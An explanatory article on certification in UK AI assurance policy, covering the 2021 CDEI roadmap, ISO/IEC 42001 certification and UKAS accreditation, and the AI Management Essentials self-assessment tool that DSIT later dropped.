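# Certification in UK AI assurance policy, from the 2021 roadmap to the AI assurance profession

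## What certification is and who provides it in the UK

Certification is an independent body's statement that it has tested a product, process, organisation or person against a set standard and found that the standard was met. The practice is much older than AI. Electrical goods carry safety marks, factories hold quality certificates, and British doctors need a certificate of completed training before they can practise as specialists. Since 2021 the British government has tried to grow a market in which such statements help people decide whether to trust AI. It published a roadmap for that market in December 2021. In 2024 it drafted a self-assessment tool for companies, which it later dropped. In September 2025 it published a second roadmap, which gave priority to certifying the people who assess AI.

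### Assurance, certification and accreditation

AI assurance, the broadest of the terms, means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, is trustworthy. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* (2026) defines it similarly, adding safety, security and "working as intended". A developer that tests its own model is doing assurance. Third-party assurance comes from a body independent of both the developer and the user.

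*Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), an early paper from CDEI, the government body that later wrote the first roadmap, divided assurance into two types. Compliance assurance, which includes certification, compares a system, organisation or individual with an existing standard and needs an independent third party. Risk assurance, which includes bias audits, is an open-ended examination of how a system works and what harm it might do, and relies on the assessor's judgement.

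In a bias audit, testers feed a system inputs and examine the outputs. They might submit two CVs of equal merit, one with a typically white British name and one with a South Asian name. The audit can show a gap in how the system treats them, but not whether the gap is too large to accept. A certifier needs someone to have set that limit beforehand. CDEI thought it unlikely that any single concept of fairness would be accepted in every context, and it named the lack of commonly accepted standards as the main barrier to compliance assurance for AI. It also doubted whether the standards then in preparation were unambiguous and measurable enough to certify against.

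Accreditation confirms that a certifier, tester or inspector is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies never certify AI companies. They oversee testing, inspection, certification and other services that show whether something meets a set of requirements. These services are collectively called conformity assessment.

### What can be certified

Certification in AI can apply to four kinds of things. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could in principle encounter all four.

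The product is the most obvious thing to certify. A certifier would test the ranking software against a performance or safety standard that sets pass marks, such as a maximum error rate. Most buyers probably imagine this kind of certificate when they hear that an AI company is "certified", and it depends more than the other kinds on the measurable standards CDEI found missing. It would also apply only to the version tested, and developers change AI software often.

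A certifier can instead examine the organisation's management system, meaning its policies, division of responsibilities, and way of finding and treating risks. The certifier assesses it against a management system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not for how well a product must perform.

The third thing that can be certified is a method of assurance. For example, a particular way of carrying out a bias audit might earn a quality mark, regardless of who used it or what they found. The last is the assessor, whose knowledge and skills a professional body can examine. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is largely about whether to certify people, certify processes or accredit firms.

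A certificate for one of these is weak evidence about the others. A well-run company can release an inaccurate model. A sound bias audit can find serious bias, and its quality mark is valid whatever the result. A qualified auditor can do careless work, or careful work on a system that turns out to be unsafe. A model that passes every test may come from a firm with no plan for responding if the next version fails.

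The accreditation rules follow the same divisions. Accreditation bodies use one international standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, for firms that certify management systems and another, ISO/IEC 17024, for bodies that certify people. PECB (2026), a company that trains and certifies professionals, gained accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024 on 18 August 2026 for two AI qualifications, Lead Implementer and Lead Auditor. Both qualifications concern AI management systems, although PECB described the accreditation as covering people who implement and audit "AI systems". The difference matters because someone can be expert in auditing a company's procedures without knowing how to test a model.

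### The public bodies

The government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in 2018. The CDEI was still part of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport at the end of the 2022–23 financial year, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Murray, 2025, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*). It then came under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was created in 2023. In February 2024 it became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, as the government announced in *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*.

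The unit no longer exists under either name. In January 2025, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) explained that DSIT was dividing the unit's work among its other teams, with AI assurance going to a new AI Opportunities Unit. DSIT itself lasted until July 2026, when a new prime minister redistributed its functions. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), assigned AI strategy to the Cabinet Office and science and innovation to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

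The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) is the national accreditation body. The government appoints it through a memorandum of understanding, which is now with the business department. UKAS operates independently, is not a regulator and does not write standards.

The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's National Standards Body, writes standards, represents the country in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and publishes British editions of international standards. It also sells certification through a company called BSI Assurance UK. The same group therefore helps draft standards and earns fees from auditing against them, which is one reason the impartiality checks in accreditation matter.

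BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, is the professional body for people who work in computing. It leads the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which the government launched in June 2026 to support a recognised AI assurance profession, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). The end of DSIT left it unclear where the consortium would sit, and Penketh wrote for BCS in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* (2026) that BCS was awaiting official confirmation.

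### One certificate, step by step

The AI certificate that British companies can obtain today is for a management system, under ISO/IEC 42001. This standard, published on 18 December 2023, was the first international management system standard for AI. Suppose the company with the applicant-ranking software wants this certificate because a large customer has asked for it.

The company first decides what the certificate should cover, known as its scope, which can be narrow. Amazon Web Services (AWS) later said that the accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate it gained in November 2024 covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Bedrock gives customers access to models built by many companies. The certificate covers how Amazon manages Bedrock and is not a test of any of those models.

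The company then builds the management system within that scope. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to assess the risks of its AI, consider the effects on the people concerned, choose controls, give named staff responsibility for them, check whether they work and correct any that do not. Our imaginary company might adopt a rule that its engineers compare shortlisting rates for men and women before each release and a named director signs off the result.

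Next it hires a certification body, which audits in two stages. In Stage 1 the auditors mainly review documents and judge whether the company is ready. In Stage 2 they look for evidence that staff do what the documents prescribe. They might pick three past releases, ask for the comparison of shortlisting rates for each, and interview the director who signed them. If they find serious failures, the company has to deal with these before it can be certified. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

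The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. The British cases look similar. In May 2026, BSI certified Accelleo, which supplies AI to the defence sector, after an audit of its AI governance (BSI, *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification*, 2026).

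Accreditation is meant to give customers a reason to trust a certification body. UKAS assesses the body against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for firms that certify any kind of management system, which covers competence, impartiality and consistency. For example, the standard forbids a certifier from selling a client advice on building the management system it will later audit.

In July 2025, ISO published a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements for bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). A separate standard exists mostly because of the skills these audits require. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, lists technical knowledge of AI, auditing experience, ethics, law and familiarity with the client's industry, and notes that one person seldom has all of these. In the same article,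 Esther Mallowah, the institute's head of technology policy, warned that ISO/IEC 42006 is commonly mistaken for a general AI audit standard. It applies only to audits of AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, so it does not cover other services a firm may offer, such as bias audits.

Accreditation bodies assess certifiers partly by reviewing their documents. NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, provides a form for this in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certifier lists its documents and fills in its part of a checklist, to which NABCB has added the ISO/IEC 42006 requirements, and NABCB's assessors complete the rest. Accreditation staff also watch the certifier's auditors carry out real audits, which the trade calls witnessing.

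UKAS checks the certifier, the certifier checks the company's management, and the company tests the model. Only the company needs to run the software. If the engineers found that it shortlisted noticeably fewer women, and the director recorded a reason for accepting the gap under the company's own risk criteria, the auditors could question the reasoning, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum gap or accuracy threshold for them to enforce. The certificate is still useful because it shows that an outsider has confirmed that the company looks for such problems, keeps records and has somebody answerable for the decision. Such companies probably build better systems on average, but the certificate does not measure the quality of this company's system.

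Even UKAS, the accreditation body, has blurred the difference between auditing an organisation's management and ensuring that its AI systems are safe. When it announced its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, it described the standard as "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent and aligned with recognised principles", which an audit of management cannot do. Its current page, *Celebrating a new milestone in responsible AI assurance*, states more exactly that an independent body has assessed the organisation's AI management system.

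### Where UKAS accreditation stands

UKAS first asked certification bodies to say by 31 March 2024 whether they were interested. By July it had six applications for the first phase of a pilot, according to *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation* (2024), a notice from BMTA, a British measurement and testing association. UKAS's *Pilot accreditation update* (2024) gives the number as eight. UKAS planned to start assessments that autumn. It still had to work out what its assessors needed to know, and it cautioned that ISO/IEC 42006, then unfinished, might affect the timing.

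The pilot took longer than the early notices suggested. UKAS issued a *Second call for expression of interest* (2025) with a June 2025 deadline. In September it named seven certification bodies as nearing completion: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TUV UK. Another twelve were working through their applications, and UKAS was witnessing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India.

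BSI (2025), the first to be accredited, announced its UKAS accreditation on 17 November 2025, almost two years after the standard came out, together with one from the Dutch accreditation body. TÜV NORD, the German group that owns TUV UK, received its British and Dutch accreditations at a ceremony on 30 January 2026, and UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for TUV UK, dated 8 June, lists ISO/IEC 42001. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation in March. LRQA has also announced its accreditation. At least four of the original seven therefore hold the accreditation. UKAS has since closed the pilot and now accepts applications as part of its normal operations.

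A buyer can check what a certifier is accredited for in its schedule, the document in which UKAS lists the standards and offices that an accreditation covers. Most of these firms have held UKAS accreditation for other standards for years, so a UKAS mark on a firm's website does not prove that its accreditation covers AI.

British companies could get ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without waiting for UKAS to accredit certifiers. In June 2025 a certifier working under American accreditation gave a cybersecurity firm what SGS's *Brookcourt Solutions Receives One of the UK's First ISO/IEC 42001...* (2025) described as one of the country's first. Other certifiers issued certificates without any accreditation. UKAS knew of this, since both of its calls asked applicants how many non-accredited certificates they had issued and in which countries.

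The number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, in Britain or worldwide, is hard to establish. UKAS's progress notices give no totals. ISO's annual survey is the usual source for such figures, but GlobalSTD's summary, *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), shows that the 2024 edition covers sixteen management system standards and omits ISO/IEC 42001. The survey counts 96,709 certificates worldwide for information security, the most similar established standard, and about 1.47 million for quality management.

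## Where the 2021 roadmap placed certification

On 8 December 2021 the government published CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, in a short version for decision makers and an extended version with the supporting research. Chris Philp, then minister for tech and the digital economy, wrote in the foreword that AI would need something like the auditing or "kitemarking" found in other sectors. The original Kitemark is a BSI quality mark that British shoppers know from goods such as motorcycle helmets. The roadmap itself gave certification a more modest place as one technique among many, and certification depended on standards that mostly did not exist yet.

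### The problem assurance was meant to solve

CDEI started from two problems. The information problem is finding out reliably whether an AI system deserves trust. The communication problem is explaining the evidence to people who could not understand a technical report, such as a manager deciding whether to buy the system. If either step fails, people may trust a bad system or refuse to use a good one, and CDEI considered both outcomes harmful.

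A certificate mainly solves the communication problem by reducing a long examination to a statement that anyone can understand, and it can be no more reliable than that examination.

The roadmap aimed for a "thriving and effective" AI assurance industry by the end of 2026. Established professional services firms and start-ups would independently verify whether AI systems did what their makers claimed. CDEI thought the industry could be worth several billion pounds if it grew like the British cyber security industry, which employed 43,000 full-time workers in 2019. The roadmap identified six priority areas: demand for assurance, a market of providers, standards, an assurance profession, regulation with requirements that assessors can check, and independent research.

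### From impact assessment to formal verification

The techniques in the roadmap differ in how exactly their subject can be measured. Impact assessment, at the least exact end, is an attempt to anticipate a system's effects on people, and it relies heavily on judgement. CDEI's example was a Canadian government questionnaire with 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation, which departments must complete for automated decision systems. Formal verification, at the other end, is a mathematical proof that software satisfies a stated requirement. It works only for requirements that can be stated exactly, so it cannot guarantee that a system's outputs are fair.

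Bias audits, compliance audits, certification and performance testing come in between. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own procedures, external regulations or the law. Certification adds a public statement of the result.

In its April 2021 paper, CDEI had classed certification, compliance audits and formal verification as compliance assurance. It put impact assessments, bias audits and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, under the more open-ended category of risk assurance. CDEI wanted the distinction because people kept choosing the wrong tool. Some used impact assessments to prove compliance, which was slow and burdensome, and others expected audits to settle broad ethical questions. CDEI suggested using compliance methods for basic quality and safety problems that recur everywhere, and impact assessments for problems specific to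 one use.

Even in the roadmap, certification did not fit its category very neatly. CDEI defined it as testing against "objective standards of quality or performance". But its example was a scheme from the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute based on five principles, including explainability and fairness, and a principle of fairness is not yet an objective standard.

### Four checks on a CV-screening tool

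Recruitment shows what each technique can contribute. The day before the roadmap came out, CDEI noted in a post, *Helping recruiters to innovate responsibly with data driven tools* (2021), that recruiters often lack the expertise to assess new software. An unfair tool can also do applicants real harm. Suppose an employer is considering software that scores CVs and passes the best to a recruiter.

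The employer would learn from an impact assessment who might be harmed and how. For instance, DSIT's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) warns that screening tools may treat employment gaps in a way that disadvantages parents, carers and disabled people. The assessment would identify this as a risk to look for, without establishing that this tool has the fault.

In an illustrative case from DSIT, a bias audit finds that a CV-scoring system may disadvantage disabled and neurodivergent applicants. The buyer goes ahead with the system but sends applicants who declare a disability to a human reviewer instead.

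A performance test would compare the tool's results with a benchmark, such as the choices of experienced recruiters. In another of DSIT's illustrations, a ranking algorithm performs 20% worse in the employer's pilot than in the tests shown before purchase, and the supplier suspects that the way the employer labels its data is the cause. A good test result may therefore not hold when the tool is used with different data.

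A certificate would show the employer whether the tool met a standard, so its value would depend on what the standard required. If the standard set a minimum accuracy and a maximum gap between groups, the employer would learn a good deal without having to interpret any statistics. No agreed standard of that kind existed in 2021. Even with one, a certificate based on the supplier's data could have missed the 20% drop.

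Commercial services combine these techniques. BABL AI, which audits hiring software under a New York City law requiring yearly bias audits, describes its work in *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* as compliance audit, certification and bias audit at once. The client tests its own software for bias. BABL AI's auditors then inspect documents, sample the test data, interview staff and give a result of pass, minor remediations or fail. The firm admits that clients can still lie, hide problems or alter results in ways its auditors cannot detect, so a pass is better evidence that the client tested for bias than that the tool is unbiased.

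### Why standards had to come first

CDEI distinguished four kinds of technical standard. Foundational standards define the vocabulary. Process standards, which include management system standards, set out how an organisation should work. Measurement standards define how to calculate metrics such as accuracy or bias, and performance standards set the acceptable result.

Certifying a product requires a performance standard, and CDEI expected these standards to come last. People must agree on what to measure before they can agree on a limit, and they had not agreed on how to measure bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and experienced recruiters consider 50 of the men and 30 of the women qualified. The software shortlists 40 of the qualified men, 24 of the qualified women and nobody else. One competent auditor could compare all applicants and find bias, because the software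 shortlisted 40% of the men and only 24% of the women. Another could compare only the qualified applicants and find no bias, because it shortlisted 80% of the men and 80% of the women in that group.

A measurement standard would at least make auditors calculate and report bias in the same way. CDEI wanted standards bodies to agree on a small number of well-defined measures of bias. Regulators, industry bodies or individual buyers could then set limits to suit their own circumstances. CDEI did not expect a universal limit, because the acceptable level of risk differs between a hospital and an advertising campaign.

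Management system standards could come early because an auditor can observe an organisation's practices more easily than their effects. CDEI compared this with early sustainability certification, which concentrated on farming practices because their environmental effects were harder to observe. It recommended that standards bodies begin with a management system standard for AI. Such a standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was already in draft.

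Process standards also help to address a limitation of performance tests, which show whether software meets its requirements but not whether those requirements were right. CDEI wrote that most accidents involving software trace back to flawed requirements rather than coding or testing errors. For example, a CV-screening tool might perfectly predict which applicants resemble past recruits when the employer needed to know who would do the job well. A sound management process makes someone responsible for checking that the requirements are right and for monitoring the system after its release. The drawback of starting with process standards was that the first certificates would cover what was easiest to certify rather than what buyers most wanted to know.

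CDEI considered most existing AI "auditing" closer to advisory work because there were no agreed standards. Such advice could be useful, but the customer had to rely on the adviser's judgement. Certification without agreed standards was more dangerous, because a certificate looks like the result of a test. If it rests only on the certifier's opinion, it may give the buyer false confidence in a bad system. A more sceptical buyer may ignore it, so the developer gains nothing from paying for it.

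### Accreditation, the next rung

CDEI called accreditation "the next rung up on the assurance ladder", above audit and certification, because accreditation bodies check the auditors and certifiers. It thought accreditation could work at three levels. A professional body could give individuals chartered status, and an accreditation body could approve either a particular service, such as a certification scheme, or a whole firm.

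The roadmap recommended narrow schemes as "a practical first step". To accredit one scheme, such as one that certifies companies against a single management standard, the accreditation body, UKAS, needs agreed requirements only in that area, whereas to vouch for a firm's AI assurance in general, it would need agreement on good practice in everything the firm sells, including bias audits, performance testing and impact assessment. When the roadmap came out, ForHumanity, an American non-profit, had already submitted a draft of one such scheme, for certification under UK data protection law, to UKAS and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

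It was unclear which body should be in charge of certification. CDEI named UKAS, BCS and ICAEW as organisations to build on, but it thought no existing professional model would transfer completely to AI, and it promised a forum where these organisations could work out options. ICAEW's *The necessary foundations for good AI assurance* (2023) reports that participants at a roundtable that year were still debating whether AI professionals needed general or sector-specific accreditation.

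During the roadmap's first year, CDEI asked companies what was holding them back, using ministerial roundtables, a symposium, interviews and an online survey. It published the results in *Industry temperature check* (2022). Many participants preferred outside assurance services to internal ones but doubted their consistency, since each provider might use different metrics. They wanted certification or accreditation to help them recognise good providers. The government's later preference for certifying people similarly focused on assessors rather than AI products. CDEI listed certification among the tools that might be available "possibly in the longer-term".

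The recruitment results gave less reason to expect that a market would grow by itself. Recruiters named lack of skills and lack of demand as their most pressing barriers. Some assumed that their suppliers had already done the necessary checks, which would give them little reason to ask for a certificate. CDEI cautioned that it had heard from fewer people in recruitment than in the other sectors.

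### Six lessons from other sectors

Early in 2023 CDEI asked experts in fields including cybersecurity, aerospace, sustainability, nuclear safety, bioethics and medical devices how mature their certification schemes were, what made them succeed and how they failed. It published the results in July as three blog posts, *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023). The posts summarise expert opinion and do not measure whether certified products caused less harm.

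Across the sectors it considered, CDEI found that certification was consistently among the last elements of governance to mature. Principles, standards and methods of assessment had to develop first. This finding supported the order the roadmap had proposed for AI.

The second lesson was to build a broad community early, so that the engineers who make the systems understand assurance too. The third was to balance robustness against flexibility. A scheme has to resist pressure to lower its requirements, which CDEI called a "race to the bottom", and be able to expel a certifier that performs badly. But if accreditation is too hard to get, new firms with better methods may never enter the market.

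CDEI also concluded that effective schemes are transparent, adaptable and usable across borders, draw on a wide range of views, and need continual monitoring. The experience behind these lessons is more informative. Some sustainability labels had little effect because consumers did not recognise them. In cybersecurity, a certificate has to be detailed enough to be meaningful but general enough to last, because more detailed certificates tend to go out of date sooner. A detailed certificate for an AI model could go out of date quickly for the same reason.

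### Whether to begin before the standards exist

The study left open whether the government should encourage voluntary certification straight away. In July 2023, ISO/IEC 42001 was awaiting approval, a standard for AI impact assessment was in committee, and one for explainability did not yet have a first draft. CDEI thought that "soft" voluntary schemes might therefore be too undeveloped to build trust. It also saw a case for starting anyway and improving the schemes through use.

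The main argument for starting early is that, if certification always matures late, waiting for every standard before trying anything could add years. A trial scheme would also show which requirements auditors can check. For example, ForHumanity wanted every audit rule to be binary, so that an organisation either complies or does not, and a trial would soon show which rules auditors disagree on.

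When certifiers share no common standard, a company has a reason to pick the most lenient one. CDEI warned that unfounded certificates would also damage trust in sound ones. Voluntary schemes also have trouble reaching the developers that most need checking, who are probably the least likely to volunteer. CDEI observed that committed firms may join because of their values or their brand, while the moderately interested need a commercial reason and the least engaged may respond only to rules.

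Later events give more support to the cautious side. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unlocking the power of AI* (2024), a working group at the University of Toronto was still calling for a viable first set of internationally recognised documents to support certification. It also wanted governments to help create demand. In 2025 DSIT judged the market too young to "develop generalisable requirements to certify organisations" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

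Even once standards exist, the question of whether to certify may remain open. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training for *Going pro?* (2025). The interviewees valued standards for making the work consistent, but some found that in practice standards restricted what an assessor could examine. Early schemes make most sense as pilots, with published criteria and claims that go no further than those criteria. A public label of the kind the minister had in mind requires much more trust, so the case for waiting is stronger.

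### Objections to the roadmap

An early detailed response was Barrance, Kazim and colleagues' (2022) *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap*, a review in the journal *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that accounting and cybersecurity were poor models because AI assurance is broader and newer, and that technology might overtake standards and certificates before these could do much good. They were also concerned that a firm that assures an AI system before any recognised certification exists gives it "implicit accreditation", and in effect takes on the risk if the system fails. They wanted assurers and developers to share that risk. All of them worked at Holistic AI, which sells AI assurance services and which CDEI had used as an example in the roadmap, so they had a commercial interest in the matter.

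Their complaint about the analogies is only partly fair, since CDEI had written that no existing profession offered a complete model. Their point about speed is stronger. ISO/IEC 42001 was in draft when the roadmap appeared and was published two years later, by which time ChatGPT had changed what most people meant by AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the same mismatch: standards take years to update, while AI capabilities change within months. The problem is worse for a fixed accuracy threshold, which may be obsolete within a year, than for a rule that a company must test each release for bias, which can stay useful through several generations of models. CDEI's decision to put management systems ahead of performance thresholds gave some protection against this.

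Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, objected that AI assurance in general is too narrow, citing CDEI's work among other examples. Most methods examine what a system does to individuals once it is in use. They generally leave out harm done while companies build it, such as dangerous mining for the metals in computer chips, badly paid data labelling and the energy that training consumes. A system could therefore earn an "ethical" label despite serious harm earlier in its supply chain. This is a good argument against broad labels, but a weaker one against a certificate that states exactly what the certifier examined.

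Some of the most serious warnings about the roadmap's plan are in the roadmap itself. CDEI observed that many assurance services focused on what most affected a client's reputation. This allowed "ethics washing", in which a company commissions only the checks that will make it look good. Independent assessors might also lack the access they need, because developers can withhold models and data to protect trade secrets.

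Even mature assurance systems fail, and CDEI gave two examples. Volkswagen programmed cars to show false emissions figures during tests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest rating to mortgage securities that proved nearly worthless. The agencies' income came largely from the issuers of those securities. AI certifiers are in a similar position, since the company seeking the certificate normally pays for the audit.

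CDEI proposed countering ethics washing by clearly defining assurance requirements across all the relevant risks and holding organisations to them. It recognised that the government might be reluctant to define them. Regulators may want specific rules they can enforce, while ministers may fear that rules written too early will be too lenient, or may feel that the state should not decide some questions of fairness.

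## DSIT's 2024 guidance and the AI Management Essentials tool

In February 2024 the government published two documents that affected certification. One was a beginner's guide to AI assurance, which gave certification a smaller role than the 2021 roadmap had. The other announced AI Management Essentials (AIME), which was to set a minimum standard for companies selling AI. By November AIME had become a voluntary questionnaire, and about a year later DSIT dropped it.

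### Certification in the 2024 guide

The 2021 roadmap treated certification as a technique in its own right. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) lists six main techniques: risk assessment, impact assessment, bias audit, compliance audit, conformity assessment and formal verification. Certification is now one of the activities that conformity assessment may include, alongside testing and inspection.

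This brought the guide closer to the vocabulary of accreditation bodies, but it left unclear whether a company could already have an AI product certified. In a passage on communicating assurance results, the government said certification might come "in the long-term". Later, it gave a made-up example of a large technology company that uses a UKAS-accredited body to certify its products, as if this were routine. It did not name the products or the standard.

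For AI products, "long-term" was more accurate. The government used a bias audit to illustrate how standards support assurance, and matched the auditor's questions to existing or planned documents. It listed ISO/IEC TR 24027 and ISO/IEC TS 12791 both for how to measure bias and for how much bias is acceptable, but neither document sets a limit.

The guide also advised companies that wanted to demonstrate good internal governance to use a UKAS-accredited body and ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, but no certifier had UKAS accreditation for that standard until November 2025. The government noted that no chartered professional body for assessors specialised in AI assurance, and suggested the UK Cyber Security Council as a possible model.

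### From minimum standard to questionnaire

DSIT first announced AIME in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its February 2024 response to a consultation on its AI white paper. The department promised to launch a "scheme" later that year to set "a minimum good practice standard for companies selling AI products and services". It also planned to consult on making the standard compulsory for suppliers to the public sector.

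One problem CDEI had found was that few customers asked for assurance. The government could use procurement to work around this without passing a law on AI. The state buys a great deal of software, so if it refused to buy AI from companies that fell below the minimum, those companies would have a commercial reason to improve. Their private customers would benefit too.

After a change of government, DSIT put out a much more modest draft for consultation on 6 November 2024. DSIT's *AI Management Essentials* (2024) presents AIME as a self-assessment tool for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, but primarily for start-ups and other small and medium-sized firms. Use would be voluntary, and DSIT now said only that it might explore compulsory use in procurement "in the future".

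DSIT's accompanying *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024) says that AIME would examine an organisation's processes, not its AI products, and that it "does not provide formal certification". DSIT drew the questions from ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. Completing the questionnaire would not show compliance with any of them. DSIT had tested a prototype in three pilots with companies, followed by three workshops.

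The questionnaire had ten sections. Three covered internal processes: a record of the organisation's AI systems, an AI policy, and fairness. Five were about managing risks through impact assessment, risk assessment, data management, bias mitigation and data protection. The last two covered how people can report problems and what the organisation tells outsiders about its systems.

DSIT suggested that a chief technology officer or software engineer answer the more technical questions, perhaps with help from an AI ethics officer, a role few small firms have.

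### One question, from answer to action point

Suppose the company with the applicant-ranking software had filled in the fairness section. It would first have confirmed that its software directly affects individuals, then answered "Yes, for all" on whether it has clear definitions of fairness for such systems. Question 3.3 in the web version, DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool (accessible)*, is about whether the company has mechanisms for detecting outcomes that are unfair by its own definitions. The company would have ticked "Not for any", because nobody there has compared shortlisting rates for men and women.

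In the finished tool, that answer would have counted towards a rating for the fairness section and produced a recommended action, perhaps to compare shortlisting rates before each release. DSIT planned to work out the ratings and recommendations after the consultation but published neither, so how far one bad answer would have lowered the rating is unknown.

This exercise is useful for a company that wants to improve, but a customer would learn less from the result because the company chooses its own definition of fairness. A company that defined fairness as applying the same formula to every CV could truthfully give the best answer to question 3.3 even if its software shortlisted far fewer women than men. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could at least demand evidence and question that definition.

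### What Cyber Essentials has that AIME lacked

DSIT's *Government response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials* (2025) sets out a plan to turn the questionnaire into an interactive decision tree "loosely based on the Cyber Essentials readiness tool". Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certification scheme, launched in 2014, for basic protection against common cyber attacks. The readiness tool is a free set of online questions that helps firms prepare for the scheme and gives them advice but no certificate. DSIT had therefore modelled AIME on a tool that prepares firms for certification, but it had no certification scheme for AIME users to go on to.

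To get the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, a firm answers questions about five kinds of technical control, including firewalls and software updates. A senior person signs a declaration that the answers are true, and an assessor from a licensed certification body marks the answers and can fail the firm. The certificate lasts twelve months. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the firm's computers, for example by scanning them for known weaknesses. Since October 2014 central government has required certification for some contracts, mainly where the supplier will handle personal data or provide certain IT services.

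AIME had no outside assessor, pass mark or certificate, and no contract depended on it. The basic level of Cyber Essentials also relies heavily on firms answering honestly, since nobody inspects their computers. But an outside assessor can reject a firm's signed answers, and a firm that lies has made a false declaration to win business.

Hiring assessors for AIME would probably have been easier than deciding what they should accept. Cyber Essentials has requirements specific enough to mark, such as installing fixes for serious vulnerabilities within 14 days of release. Some AIME questions, such as whether all employees can read the AI policy, could be marked in the same way, but others could not. Before an assessor could fail a company for lacking "clear definitions of fairness", somebody would have to decide which definitions were good enough, which was the difficulty CDEI had described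 in 2021.

### What the 65 responses asked for

The consultation closed on 29 January 2025 with 65 responses, 61 through an online survey and four by email. They came from businesses of all sizes, trade associations, professional bodies, researchers and legal services, according to the consultation page, DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool*. DSIT's summary of the results used phrases such as "vast majority" and gave no figures, so readers cannot check whether small firms were more critical than large ones. A single response could also represent many people. The law firm Cripps, for example, assembled a group of 49 participants, ranging from very large companies to small and medium-sized ones.

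Most respondents liked AIME. CIPL (2025), a data policy think tank, thought it would particularly help organisations with little experience of AI governance or few resources for it. ICAEW, the accountants' institute, agreed that small firms struggle to keep up with the many rules and standards, and wrote in its *AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025) that such a tool "could be vital". RAI UK, a responsible AI research programme, found the structure logical but noted that the questionnaire did not cover the consequences of using or not using the tool. It thought AIME could remind a firm that it needed certain processes and documents, without explaining every step towards adopting AI properly.

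The main complaint was that all organisations had to answer the same questions. Respondents wanted separate routes depending on an organisation's size and on whether it built or bought AI. For example, one question in the draft is whether firms that buy pre-trained AI have records of "the full extent of the data" used to train it. A small recruitment agency that subscribes to a chatbot could answer yes only if the chatbot's developer disclosed this information, and respondents pointed out that buyers often cannot see their suppliers' training data. Without that disclosure, the agency would have to give a worse answer because of something it could not change.

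An overwhelming majority of respondents agreed that a procurement requirement would encourage good practice. Most also accepted that it could harm competition, since large companies would find the form easier to complete and small ones might stop bidding. Respondents proposed ways to reduce this risk, including lighter requirements for small suppliers or low-value contracts, and a gradual introduction.

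Several organisations backed the use of AIME in procurement or set conditions for it. The Cripps group was in favour despite the drawbacks, and thought that common minimum standards might even make competition fairer. The CIPD, the professional body for human resources, found the tool clear, but its *Our response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials tool* argued that small firms would need more support if the tool became part of procurement. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, insisted in *DSIT Consultation* that any assurance tool delivered through procurement must fit the rules public bodies already follow. It also wanted closer links with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which public bodies use to publish how they use algorithms in decisions.

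Respondents also told DSIT that somebody would have to audit the answers if contracts depended on them. This request came closest to certification. It conflicts with the concern about small firms, because audits cost money. But an unaudited requirement could be worse for them, since an honest small supplier might lose a contract to a competitor that ticked "yes" throughout. Cyber Essentials offers one compromise, with a cheap check of the answers at the basic level and technical tests at the higher one.

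### Why DSIT dropped AIME

In the web version of the government response, *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, DSIT said that it "will not be publishing AIME" and therefore would not require it in procurement. It planned simpler guidance on basic governance for small and medium-sized firms that deploy AI. The web version was updated on 6 February 2026, and the PDF version is dated December 2025.

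DSIT's main reason was that AIME was too broad. Because it did not account for differences in size and role, the tool "struggled to meet the diverse needs of different users". The department also considered it too complex for small firms and pointed to existing support, such as BridgeAI, a publicly funded programme that helps businesses adopt AI.

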